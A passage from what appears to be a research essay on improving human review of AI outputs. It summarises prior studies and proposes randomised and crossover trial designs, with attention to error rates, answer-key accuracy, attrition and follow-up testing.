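| Early failure in the spacecraft simulation | 44 | 1 | 50% to 78% |
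| Traffic light for physicians | 36 | 3 | 50% to 71% |
| Extra typing in the emissions task | about 1,390 | 4 | 50% to 53% |

Only the emissions experiment was large enough to reliably detect a ten-point improvement. The stimulant trials mostly compared people with themselves, which requires fewer participants, but none of them measured how well people review AI outputs.

### A trial that would test transfer directly

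Researchers could test most of the assumptions together by randomly assigning reviewers to the course or to an unrelated course of the same length, then having everyone review real outputs from the AI system they use at work. These outputs would contain the system's own errors at their natural rate, and the researchers would score false alarms as well as hits.

A trial with a realistic error rate takes a lot of reviewers' time. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 200 to see ten errors, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. The answer key also has to be very accurate. If the experts who prepare it wrongly mark 5% of the correct outputs as errors, about half of the outputs marked as errors will actually be correct. At least two experts should therefore check each apparent error independently.

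The researchers could randomly give some people in each group a set in which half of the outputs are wrong, to find out how much laboratory hit rates depend on frequent errors. They could also seed errors in part of the material to test whether people who catch those also catch the natural ones.

Reviewers would then judge outputs from a newer model that they had not seen in training. About two months later, they would take another test with new outputs and no reminder of the course. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, 19% of those who finished the training did not complete the follow-up test eight weeks later. At that rate, a trial that needs 108 people per group at the end would have to start with about 134.

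An employer whose staff already review AI outputs could do this more cheaply. It could randomly choose who takes the course first, then have experts recheck a random sample of the outputs each group accepted or flagged. This would be a randomised version of what happened by accident at HEC Paris.

A drug trial could use the same material in a crossover design, where each participant takes the drug and a placebo on different days and completes a standard attention test each day. If the drug improved attention but not review, and the trial was large enough to detect a useful gain in review, that would be good evidence against relying on attention tests. If the drug improved both, researchers could check whether the people whose attention improved most also caught the most additional errors.
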